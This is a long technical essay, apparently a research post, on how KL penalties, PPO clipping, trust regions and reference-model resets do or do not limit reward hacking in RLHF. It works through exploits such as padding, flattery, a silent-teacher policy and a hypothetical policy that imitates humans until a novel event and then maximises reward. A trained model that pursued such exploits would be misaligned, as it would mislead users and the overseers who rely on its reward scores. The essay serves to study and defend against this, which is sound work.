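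| 30 | 29% | 0.004 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 75% | 0.004 | 0.075 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 96% | 0.0009 | 0.096 | 6.4 |

No update has a KL above about 0.005 nats, half the target that worked best for PPO's adaptive penalty on simulated robots, and all fifty sum to about 0.1 nats. Yet the policy ends 6.4 nats from where it started. An engineer watching only the per-update KL would see it rise slightly around update 35, then fall once the policy almost always uses the exploit, because there is little probability left to move.

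A stricter limit on each update doesn't reduce the total distance travelled. With λ = 50, the run takes 500 updates instead of 50 to reach exactly the same policy.

The lack of a limit on total distance is an advantage for someone who trusts the reward. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026), a paper on robot control, adds a trust region around the previous iterate and stresses that this "does not bias the final solution" of the policy improvement step. The same property makes the trust region unsuitable as a safeguard against reward hacking, which has to change that solution.

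The Kimi approximation doesn't limit the total distance either. It uses the average reward in place of a normalising term that is hard to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to adding a second penalty, based on the χ² divergence. That penalty is strongest when the average reward is low, so it makes updates more conservative early in training. But it also measures distance from $\pi_t$, so its reference point moves with the policy.

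With sampling, real growth would start later and be more erratic than the table shows, because an update can't directly reinforce an exploit that doesn't appear in the sampled answers. With 64 answers per prompt, the number used in DeepSeekMath, an answer with probability 0.001 appears in about 6% of groups. I wouldn't rely on this delay for safety, since many exploits (flattery, padding, confident tone) work on thousands of prompts, and reinforcing them on one prompt can make them more likely on others.

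### Why the nats do not add up

People are used to distances that add. If no step is longer than a metre, fifty steps cover at most fifty metres. KL divergence behaves more like the *square* of a distance. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the relevant fact to simplify their algorithm: at the current policy, both the KL divergence and its gradient are zero. The first term that matters for a small step of size $h$ is therefore quadratic,

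$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12 F h^2,$$

where $F$ measures how sensitive the distribution is to the step. One jump of size $nh$ costs $n^2$ times as much as a step of size $h$. Cover the same ground in $n$ separate steps, starting the measurement afresh each time, and the total is only $n$ times as much. Splitting the journey makes it look shorter by a factor of $n$.

For policy mirror descent one can do better than an approximation. Add the KL divergence in both directions between consecutive policies, and most of the terms cancel:

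$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{t+1})=\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r]\Big).$$

The right-hand side, summed over the run, telescopes to the total gain in proxy reward divided by λ. In the example the reward can rise by at most 1, so with λ = 5 the sum cannot exceed 0.2 nats, however many updates are made. The same calculation between $\pi_0$ and $\pi_n$ gives the total gain times $n/\lambda$. After fifty updates, the sum is 0.19 nats and the figure between $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{50}$ is 9.6 nats.

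Pinsker's inequality, which Achiam and colleagues also use, bounds the total variation distance (the share of probability that has moved from some answers to others) by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A limit of 0.005 nats per update therefore lets each update move up to 5% of the probability. In the example, update 35 takes the exploit from 47% to 52%, right at that bound. The total variation bounds do add up across updates, so after twenty such updates the bound reaches 100% and the limit no longer rules out any change.

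A hard constraint like TRPO's also leaves the total distance unlimited, and it lets a rare exploit grow faster at first. At 0.005 nats per update, a single update can take the exploit from 0.1% to 0.8%, slightly above the level at which the reference penalty with β = 0.5 would hold it permanently. Reaching 96% takes fewer than 30 updates.

### Mixing the two penalties

What happens when both penalties are active? He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, put them into one formula with a dial between them:

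$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[A]-\beta\Big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big).$$

Here β is the total strength and α is the share that goes to the reference model. The exact solution of one update is

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\exp(A/\beta).$$

For a single prompt the advantage $A$ is the reward minus a constant, and the constant disappears when the probabilities are normalised. Write $\pi_t\propto\pi_0\exp(c_t\,r)$ as before, and the update becomes a rule for one number:

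$$c_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,c_t+\frac1\beta .$$

Each update adds $1/\beta$ of new push and the reference model takes back a fraction α of what has built up. The two balance when $\alpha c=1/\beta$, so

$$c_\infty=\frac{1}{\alpha\beta}.$$

In the long run the mixture acts as a plain reference penalty with coefficient αβ. The share that goes to the last policy affects only the speed. With β = 5 throughout, the exploit's probability in the example develops like this:

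| Share of the penalty on the reference model (α) | After 10 updates | After 50 | After 200 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 37% | 95% | 96% |
| 0 | 0.7% | 96% | nearly 100% | 100% |

After ten updates, all three settings look equally harmless, so someone who tuned α on short runs would have no warning that one value leads to 0.7% and another to 96%.

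The derivation also shows that tuning the stability penalty doesn't weaken the reference penalty, as long as the reference coefficient stays fixed. Suppose the coefficients are β = 0.5 for the reference model and λ = 4.5 for the last policy, which is He and colleagues' formula with a total of 5 and α = 0.1. Raising λ to 45 slows training but doesn't change the policy it converges to. If the total is fixed and α sets the split, however, giving more weight to stability weakens the protection that the reference penalty provides.

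He and colleagues argue that ordinary PPO with a reference penalty confines each update to the overlap of two regions, one around $\pi_0$ and one around $\pi_t$, and that this overlap shrinks as training moves the policy away from its start, making high-reward policies outside it unreachable. They use an adjustable mixture instead, which is mathematically the same as a single penalty toward a blended reference, $\pi_0^{\alpha}\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. This reference moves with the policy, so it better covers what the policy has learned to do well.

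I find only part of this convincing. In the exact analysis, the region around $\pi_t$ never makes anything unreachable, since the policy can get anywhere in small steps. Only the reference penalty can put something out of reach, and lowering its coefficient relaxes it. The blended reference is an improvement if the policy is moving toward better answers, but it will also follow the policy toward an exploit. With α = 0.02 in the example, the blended reference ends up giving the exploit 95% probability. Any real advantage of mixing has to come from the path training takes to its final policy.

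Their experiments leave room for such an advantage without isolating it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-7B, on prompts for a helpful assistant, with a larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, supplying the reward. Dual-PPO replaces clipping with the mixed penalty, and Dual-PPO-Clip uses both:

| Method | Weight on the reference model (αβ, or β for PPO) | Mean reward | Win rate over the starting model |
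|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.03 | 9.07 | 80.9% |
| Dual-PPO | 0.006 | 9.52 | 88.4% |
| Dual-PPO-Clip | 0.009 | 9.58 | 90.4% |

By the fixed-point formula, Dual-PPO's reference penalty was one-fifth as strong as PPO's and below the lowest value (0.01) in the range searched for PPO. One would expect a higher reward from that alone. The methods also differed in learning rate and in the number of passes over each batch. The judge was again Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which had also supplied the training reward, so an answer that exploited its quirks would have counted as an improvement.

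There may be an even simpler explanation. Dual-PPO puts both penalties inside the reward. Rane and colleagues' PPO computes its reference penalty once, when it scores the batch. If Dual-PPO computes both of its penalties at that point too, the policy hasn't yet moved from $\pi_t$, so the penalty on that distance is zero and Dual-PPO is equivalent to PPO with a weaker reference penalty.

The evidence for their final method, DAR (Dual-regularized Advantage Regression), is better. DAR turns the same objective into a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning. With GPT-4-Turbo as an outside judge, DAR beat the starting model 92.4% of the time, averaged over summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. DAR's weight on the reference model was 0.005, while GRPO's was 0.04. But the search range for GRPO went down to 0.001, so a weak penalty doesn't obviously account for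 DAR's whole lead.

One plot shows DAR reaching higher rewards than its rivals at the same KL, but for DAR the horizontal axis is the blended KL. At α = 0.1, this is a tenth of the distance from the starting model plus nine tenths of the distance from the last policy, which is tiny at every update. A DAR model could therefore be several times further from its starting model than a GRPO model at the same point on that axis.

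He and colleagues also lowered α step by step while keeping the total fixed at 0.05. Performance and answer length both rose. At α = 0, the only penalty left was the one toward the last policy, which limits the size of each step. Although that penalty was at full strength, they report reward hacking, with needlessly long answers, 8% of which never produced an end marker.

### Resetting the reference model

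A reference reset is a less frequent version of the same drift. Suppose training runs to convergence with penalty β, replaces the reference model with the result, and starts again on the same reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what this does. Stage $k$ ends at

$$\pi^{(k)}\;\propto\;\pi^{(k-1)}\exp(r/\beta)\;\propto\;\pi_0\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r}{\beta}\right),$$

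which is the optimal policy for a single stage with coefficient $\beta/k$. In the running example, one stage at β = 0.5 holds the exploit at 0.7%. Five stages at β = 0.5 equal one stage at β = 0.1, and the exploit ends at 96%. A report on such a run could truthfully state that the reference penalty was on the whole time with β = 0.5. With a reset after every update, β is simply λ.

The formula describes only where exact optimisation ends, so it can't predict the true reward along the way. In Ackermann and colleagues' own runs, resetting the reference gave a higher true reward than a weaker fixed penalty. Developers who reset the reference, as in ProRL, also do so for other reasons, mainly to keep training going.

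*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* makes the strongest theoretical case for resets. Its argument starts from *coverage*, the average number of samples needed from a model to see a best-scoring answer. The paper constructs a problem in which the base model has good coverage (at most six samples), but plain policy gradient still needs exponentially many steps. The expected reward rises throughout, while the probability of the best answer falls nearly to zero, leaving almost no learning signal.

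A penalty toward the base model can't both preserve coverage and let the policy get close to the best possible reward. For the policy to come within ε of that reward, the coefficient has to shrink in proportion to ε, and a penalty that weak takes effect only after coverage is lost. A strong penalty keeps the coverage but leaves the policy far from the optimum. With resets, each stage uses a strong penalty and makes a modest local improvement, and the stages together reach the global optimum. The paper proves this for a simplified class of models that learn on top of frozen features.

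This is good news if the reward is correct. But "best answer" in these theorems means the answer that scores highest under whatever reward is in use. In the two-answer example, that is the exploit, which has a coverage of 1,000 samples, so a method guaranteed to find rare high-scoring answers efficiently will find it. The reference penalty is meant to keep training from reaching the optimum when the reward is flawed, although falling short of the optimum is a defect when the reward is correct.

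### What step limits do contribute to safety

A step limit does make it possible to stop in time. Under exact optimisation, stopping after $n$ updates gives the same policy as a reference penalty of β = λ/$n$, so stopping at update 10 with λ = 5 is equivalent to β = 0.5. The exploit goes from 5% to 75% in two updates if λ is 0.5, and in twenty if λ is 5. With λ = 5, a team that tests the policy every ten updates would find the exploit at 5% and again at 29%, with time to intervene.

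The proxy reward keeps rising throughout training, so the team can't use it to find the point where the model starts to get worse. They could use a second reward model, human judgements on fresh prompts, or the accumulated distance from the starting model instead. A step limit gives the team time to check, but they still have to do the checking.

Constrained policy optimization builds a check into every update. Achiam and colleagues designed it for tasks in which the engineer can write down a cost as well as a reward, for instance a cost of 1 whenever a robot is in an unsafe state. Let $J_C(\pi)$ be the policy's expected total cost and $d$ the most that the engineer will accept. Each update maximises the estimated reward subject to two conditions: the estimated cost must stay below $d$, and the average KL from the last policy must stay below δ. The second condition is there because the cost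 estimate, like TRPO's surrogate, is reliable only near the last policy. The result is a bound on how badly one update can break the rule:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost, as judged under the old policy.

The possible excess doesn't accumulate over the run, because $d$ stays fixed and every update has to meet it again. In that respect, $d$ serves the same purpose as the reference model. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$, and halving δ shrinks it by only about 30%.

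In practice, constrained policy optimization did much better than its guarantee. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle wider than the permitted area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. The method brought the cost close to its limit and kept it there. They also ran TRPO, which limits the step size but has no cost constraint, and it learned to exceed the cost limit. Small steps kept both learners stable, but the explicit cost constraint was needed to keep the robots within bounds.

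They also tried subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. On one task, the robot incurred enormous costs with a multiplier of 1, and with a multiplier of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Results may be just as sensitive to the choice of a fixed β, though the experiment didn't test that.

The method is hard to apply to reward hacking because it needs a cost function that detects the bad behaviour. If developers could list every exploit of a reward model in advance, they could fix the reward model itself.

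### Clipping does not strictly enforce even the limit per update

Everything so far assumes that the step limit works, but PPO's clip, the usual limit, works only approximately. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) measured probability ratios in standard control tasks and found ratios above 4 on almost all of them, although the clipping window ended at 1.2. The other samples in the batch can push a clipped ratio further out, and so can the optimiser's momentum. Over a million samples, the conditions for this held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

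The KL divergence can be large even when the probability ratio is inside the clipping window. Wang and colleagues prove that it can be infinite when there are three or more possible actions. For example, the sampled action may keep the same probability, so its ratio is 1, while a second action's probability drops to zero and a third's rises by the same amount. Clipping does not prevent this because it checks only the sampled action's ratio.

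This problem is worse for language models because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that clipping uses one noisy sample to estimate the change in the whole distribution. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, just inside a window of 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping has no effect. Yet the KL divergence of that change is at least 0.18 nats, more than thirty times that of the largest update in the two-answer example. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100 and clipping takes effect, although the KL divergence can be as little as 0.001 nats.

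In small experiments by Rane and colleagues, token probabilities moved outside the clipping window on average, even though clipping was on the whole time. They made four passes over each batch with a 1-billion-parameter model and recorded the average absolute change in a token's log-probability since the policy generated the batch. The clipping window runs from −0.22 to +0.18 in log-probability change. The average was 0.3 to 0.5 late in training under PPO, and mostly between 5 and 13 under GRPO. They used groups of only two answers, so larger systems may well behave better.

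Even if clipping enforced its limit perfectly, the increases it allows would compound. If the exploit were a single token and no batch could raise its probability by more than 20%, that probability could still grow from 0.1% to over 50% in 35 batches.

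## How much protection a fixed reference model gives against a flawed reward

In the two-answer example, fifty updates raised the probability of the exploit from 0.1% to 96%, although their KL divergences summed to only about 0.1 nats. Limiting the KL divergence from the *starting* model to 0.1 nats would have kept that probability to about 4%. But this guarantee weakens quickly as the limit grows, and real training runs move far from the starting model.

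### What a KL budget rules out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the reference model, a small KL divergence keeps it very unlikely. A 5% limit on total variation distance would not guarantee this, because it would let the policy give 5% probability to an answer that the reference model never writes. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ would be infinite for such a policy.

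To see how much protection a given budget buys, let $E$ be the set of answers that show some behaviour. Write $p$ for its probability under the reference model and $q$ for its probability under the trained policy. The KL divergence splits exactly into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\Big[q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\Big]+q\,\mathrm{KL}_E+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{not }E}.$$

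The bracket depends only on how often the behaviour occurs. The other two terms measure how the policy has rearranged probability among the answers inside $E$ and among those outside it. Neither can be negative, so

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality: reducing each answer to a yes or a no can't increase the KL divergence. The bound is tight, because a policy that changes only the frequency of the behaviour reaches it exactly. Solving for $q$ gives the highest frequency that each budget allows:

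| Total KL from the reference model (nats) | Behaviour starts at 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 22% | 10% | 6% |
| 6.9 | 100% | 55% | 36% |
| 21 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Raising a behaviour's probability from $p$ to 1 takes $\ln(1/p)$ nats of KL divergence, which is 6.9 nats for a behaviour that starts at one in a thousand. The behaviour is a million times rarer in the last column than in the first, but its maximum probability at 1 nat falls only from 22% to 6%.

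Training penalises the average KL over prompts. The bound still holds for the behaviour's overall frequency, but the policy can diverge much more on some prompts than on others. An average of 0.1 nats allows 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest.

### Real runs spend far more

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with no reference penalty in the loss. When the score from a stronger, held-out reward model peaked, the KL divergence over whole answers was 27.2 nats for PPO and 38.8 for GRPO. Within a budget of 27.2 nats, training could make a behaviour that the starting model shows once in 670 billion answers appear in every answer. It could do the same within Ziegler's target of 8 nats for any behaviour more common than one in 3,000 answers.

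Best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training, gives a sense of scale. The software draws $n$ answers from the reference model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence of this procedure is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses to calculate about 6 nats for $n=1{,}000$ and about 10 for $n=60{,}000$. If the answer that the reward model scores highest is an exploit that the reference model produces one time in a thousand, best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. The bound allows 90% at that divergence, so even this simple procedure gets most of the way to the worst case.

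A KL budget large enough for ordinary learning is too large to serve the safety purpose of ruling out the exploit. By this bound, keeping a one-in-a-thousand behaviour below 1% requires a total budget of 0.014 nats per answer, about one two-thousandth of what the PPO run used. That leaves room for little useful learning. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 10% to 50% takes at least 0.51 nats, and the same 0.51 nats could instead raise the probability of the exploit from 0.1% to 13%.

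A penalty sets a price instead of a budget, so it can do better than the worst case if the exploit isn't worth the price. Let Δ be the gap between the exploit's highest score and the average score of ordinary answers from the reference model. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the exploit's odds are at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times what they were under the reference model. Keeping it between 0.1% and 1% therefore requires roughly

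$$\beta\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta}{2.3}.$$

If an exploit scores one point too high, the guarantee requires a β of about 0.43. With Ziegler's 0.1, the guarantee fails once the exploit scores more than 0.23 points too high, and with the 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, the limit is 0.0023 points. Developers normally stop long before training reaches the optimum, so these figures don't predict what happened in those runs. They show that the penalty by itself gives very little protection at the coefficients developers commonly choose. To choose β for safety, developers first need to estimate how badly the reward can be wrong.

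### A small average can hide a large change

Training logs often report KL per token, which makes distances look small. This would have been misleading in an experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, played a student, and a policy trained from the same model played the teacher. The teacher earned more reward the more positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty coefficient, but the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy or never learned anything. So they built a policy that could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

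The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. Saying nothing added much to the KL divergence only at the start. After a few empty turns, the base model also assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing added almost nothing. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model better than the 10-nat policy 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

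A total budget of 10 nats averages 0.04 nats per token over the whole conversation, and even less over a longer one. Yet the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise engineers to think in terms of total KL.

Other work finds the same concentration. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter model with versions trained by reinforcement learning on rule-checked rewards. The next-token distribution barely changed at more than 83% of positions under DAPO, a recipe with no reference penalty, and at more than 98% under a more conservative recipe. But when the team replaced a small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices, accuracy fell back to the base model's level. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found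 that the two models it compared differed most at the start of the answer and mostly agreed after that. The changes in these experiments were improvements, but a harmful change could be just as concentrated.

Total KL predicts diffuse damage, such as forgetting, much better than it predicts exploits, because forgetting adds up over many small changes while an exploit may need only one. Lambert reports experiments in which forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracked KL from the initial model, measured on the new task's data ($R^2=0.96$).

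### The reference model may not deserve the trust

The guarantee is relative to the reference model, which only imitates the people whose behaviour its developers trust, so a policy can stay close to the model without staying close to those people. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitation takes it 0.5% of the time because it is uncertain. The imitation is still excellent by the usual standard, since $\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{imitation})$ is only 0.005 nats. If a policy copies the imitation exactly, its KL divergence from the imitation is zero, but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{person})$ is infinite.

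The silent teacher probably exploited a gap between the reference model and real teachers. A KL budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain only if the reference model already gives it a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the policy was probably further from real teachers than from the reference model.

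They also prove a more worrying result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and favours the shortest. Some of those explanations amount to "acts like a human until an event that has never happened before, then maximises reward". Before the event, such an explanation makes the same predictions as the ordinary human one, so no amount of data from that period can distinguish them. The imitator favours it less only because its description is longer, and that extra length also limits the KL penalty a policy incurs for acting on it. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, a policy can wait for the event and then pursue near-maximal reward with only a modest KL penalty, even if no human would ever behave that way. More training data reduces this problem only extremely slowly.

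No real model is that imitator, and the teacher experiment supports only part of the argument. The theorem supposes that a behaviour is simple because it maximises reward. Silence was simple and incurred little KL penalty, but its simplicity didn't come from maximising reward. Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation assigns to it and uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. With high probability, any policy within $b$ nats of that model is also within $b$ nats of the human, but they had no practical way to build the model.

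### Heavy-tailed errors can defeat any KL limit

Everything above assumes that the reward's errors are limited in size. Kwa and colleagues ask what happens when they aren't. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The outcome depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare among the reference model's answers. A distribution is heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay.

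If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target average proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's as the KL goes to zero. When both conditions hold, there are policies with an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL, and almost no gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

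To construct such a policy, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of answers that score above it to $c/t$, scaling everything else down evenly. Those answers score at least $t$, so together they add about $c$ or more to the average. If the reference model exceeds the threshold with probability $F(t)$, the cost is close to

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{F(t)}.$$

Take $c=10$ and compare a heavy tail, $F(t)=t^{-3}$, with a light one, $F(t)=e^{-t}$:

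| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

The KL divergence levels off near 10 nats with the light tail but approaches zero with the heavy tail. In the heavy-tailed case, the resulting policy behaves normally 99.99% of the time, so a few test prompts would probably not reveal its abnormal behavior.

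The paper also finds that if the error $X$ and the true reward $V$ are both light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, loosening the penalty drives the true reward up without limit. This is mainly because $X$ and $V$ are independent. The weight $\exp(U/\beta)$ in the penalised optimum is the product of $\exp(V/\beta)$ and $\exp(X/\beta)$, so under independence the policy raises the true reward just as much as it would if the reward model made no errors.

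Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of actual reward models have light or heavy tails, using two models with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which suggests light tails. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings, with a method developed for attacking chatbots. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. At the same divergence, a policy could gain far more by giving only the best-scoring 1 in 600,000 of its ordinary answers.

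These results are decent evidence that the catastrophic case didn't apply to those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings. Kwa and colleagues also stress that the theorem doesn't predict where training ends up, because many other policies score highly too. An optimiser that learns from samples has to find the extreme answers first, and in the last row of the table their starting probability is one in $10^{15}$. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case altogether. For example, a rule-checked reward of 0 or 1 can't have a heavy tail, although the rare-event bound still applies to it unchanged. Clipping an unbounded score also bounds it, but has a drawback: a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

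The weakest assumption Kwa and colleagues make is that errors are independent of true quality. If errors were independent and light-tailed, overoptimisation shouldn't occur, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had already observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality, and they show that a small dependence is enough. Suppose the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among middling answers. Selecting for very high scores then selects middling answers, and the average true reward returns to its starting level.

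Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the true reward and the error are independent. If the two are jointly Gaussian and the true reward varies more than the error, selecting for a high proxy still raises the true reward. If the error is heavy-tailed and largest for the worst answers, the same selection drives the true reward to its minimum. Light tails alone don't make a loose penalty safe, however. In the Gaussian case, if the error has twice the standard deviation of the true reward and a correlation of −0.75 with it, the expected true reward falls by 0.25 points for every point the proxy rises.

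### A hedge for errors nobody has found

Wang, Liu and Blanchet raise a more basic objection to the penalty, which they call "a last-resort hedge". They argue that it limits the damage by limiting how far the policy moves, but that the policy still maximises the same faulty score within that range. They think the remedy is a better reward.

The objection is correct as far as it goes. But their own analysis gives a reason to keep watching the distance. For any $\lambda>0$ (here just a free constant), with $h$ the absolute error of the reward model on an answer,

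$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\;\le\;\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big).$$

The second term depends only on how wrong the reward is on the reference model's answers, so only the KL term can grow during training. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the second term is infinite and the bound is useless, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' theorem. Wang, Liu and Blanchet propose a method that uses the fact that only the KL term can grow. It adjusts the reward to account for other plausible rewards, and includes a wider range of them as the policy gets further from the reference model.

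The initial range was set by comparing the training reward with a stronger reward model on a pilot set of answers. A team that has a stronger reward model can do the same, or train on that model directly. A limit on distance from the reference model requires neither a stronger reward model nor a list of the reward's mistakes, so it is useful against errors that nobody has discovered, provided it is tight enough to constrain the trained model.

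The two remedies can also work together, if engineers don't confuse their settings. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lowers the reward wherever the reward model is unsure. For a normally distributed estimate with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the corrected reward is $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where β controls how strongly uncertainty is penalized. The paper notes that this β and the reference penalty's β "play distinct roles", but gives them the same value for simplicity. Doubling the shared β makes the reference penalty twice as strong but halves the deduction for uncertainty.

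### Why a step limit can't take over

A step limit shares these weaknesses and adds others, so they are not a reason to rely on one instead. The rare-event bound can be applied to a single update, but then $p$ is the exploit's probability under the previous policy. By update 30 in the two-answer example, that probability was 29%, so the exploit was no longer rare. The trust problem also gets worse, because the comparison model has already been trained on the flawed reward.

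Using a trust region around the last policy doesn't make heavy tails easier to handle. Kwa and colleagues' theorem holds for any starting distribution, including the last policy's. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under that policy, even an arbitrarily small trust region contains policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward, and a single update could in principle reach one.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Without a reference penalty, the KL from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO's implicit penalty toward a recent policy made it grow much more slowly but did not cap it. The slower growth appeared to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit reference penalty, though the researchers couldn't explain why.

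A stricter safeguard would keep the fixed reference but replace the KL penalty with a cap on how much more probable any single answer can become. If no answer could become more than ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, an exploit that starts at one in a thousand could never pass 1%, however high its score or heavy the reward's tail. The same cap would apply to an equally rare *correct* answer, which is a serious drawback when the point of training is to make rare good answers common.

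## How the choice of KL estimator changes what is penalised

The calculations so far assume that the reference penalty equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. No training run computes this exactly, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Even at a single token position, summing over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory. The software instead estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy sampled. Engineers have tended to pick a low-noise estimate for stability. The estimate that GRPO made popular, used the way GRPO uses it, reverses the direction of the penalty, so training limits $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which grows very little when a new exploit appears.

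### Three estimates of one number

In a 2020 blog post, John Schulman, the first author of the TRPO and PPO papers, compared three estimates that need only the two models' probabilities for a sampled answer or token $y$. With $w=\pi_0(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

$$k_1=-\ln w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\ln w .$$

$k_1$ is the definition of KL divergence applied to one sample. Its average is exactly right, but single values vary widely. If a policy has moved from an even split between two answers to 52–48, the divergence is 0.0008 nats, but $k_1$ is +0.039 for one answer and −0.041 for the other, each about fifty times the true value in size. $k_3$ gives 0.00076 and 0.00085. Its extra term, $w-1$, averages zero over the policy's samples, so it removes most of the noise without changing the average. $k_2$ is about as steady as $k_3$ but slightly biased.

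Before $k_3$ became common, practitioners already accepted a less accurate KL estimate for the sake of stability. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports that AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for RLHF research, replaced negative values of $k_1$ with zero, and it did the same "for stabilized training". In the 52–48 example, this inflates the average about 25-fold. It does little to weaken the protection against exploits, because an exploit that has become more probable has a positive $k_1$, which the change doesn't affect.

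GRPO uses the $k_3$ estimator. According to *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025), GRPO's developers justified this choice by citing Schulman's post and calling $k_3$ unbiased. Its value is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, but training uses its gradient.

### In the reward or in the loss

PPO-style RLHF puts the penalty inside the reward, where the estimate is a fixed number like any other part of the score. GRPO makes it a separate loss term, and the software differentiates the formula itself. Write $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)$ for the direction that makes $y$ more probable. For any estimate $k$ averaged over fresh samples from the policy,

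$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla_\theta k]}_{\text{penalty as a loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,s]}_{\text{penalty in the reward}} .$$

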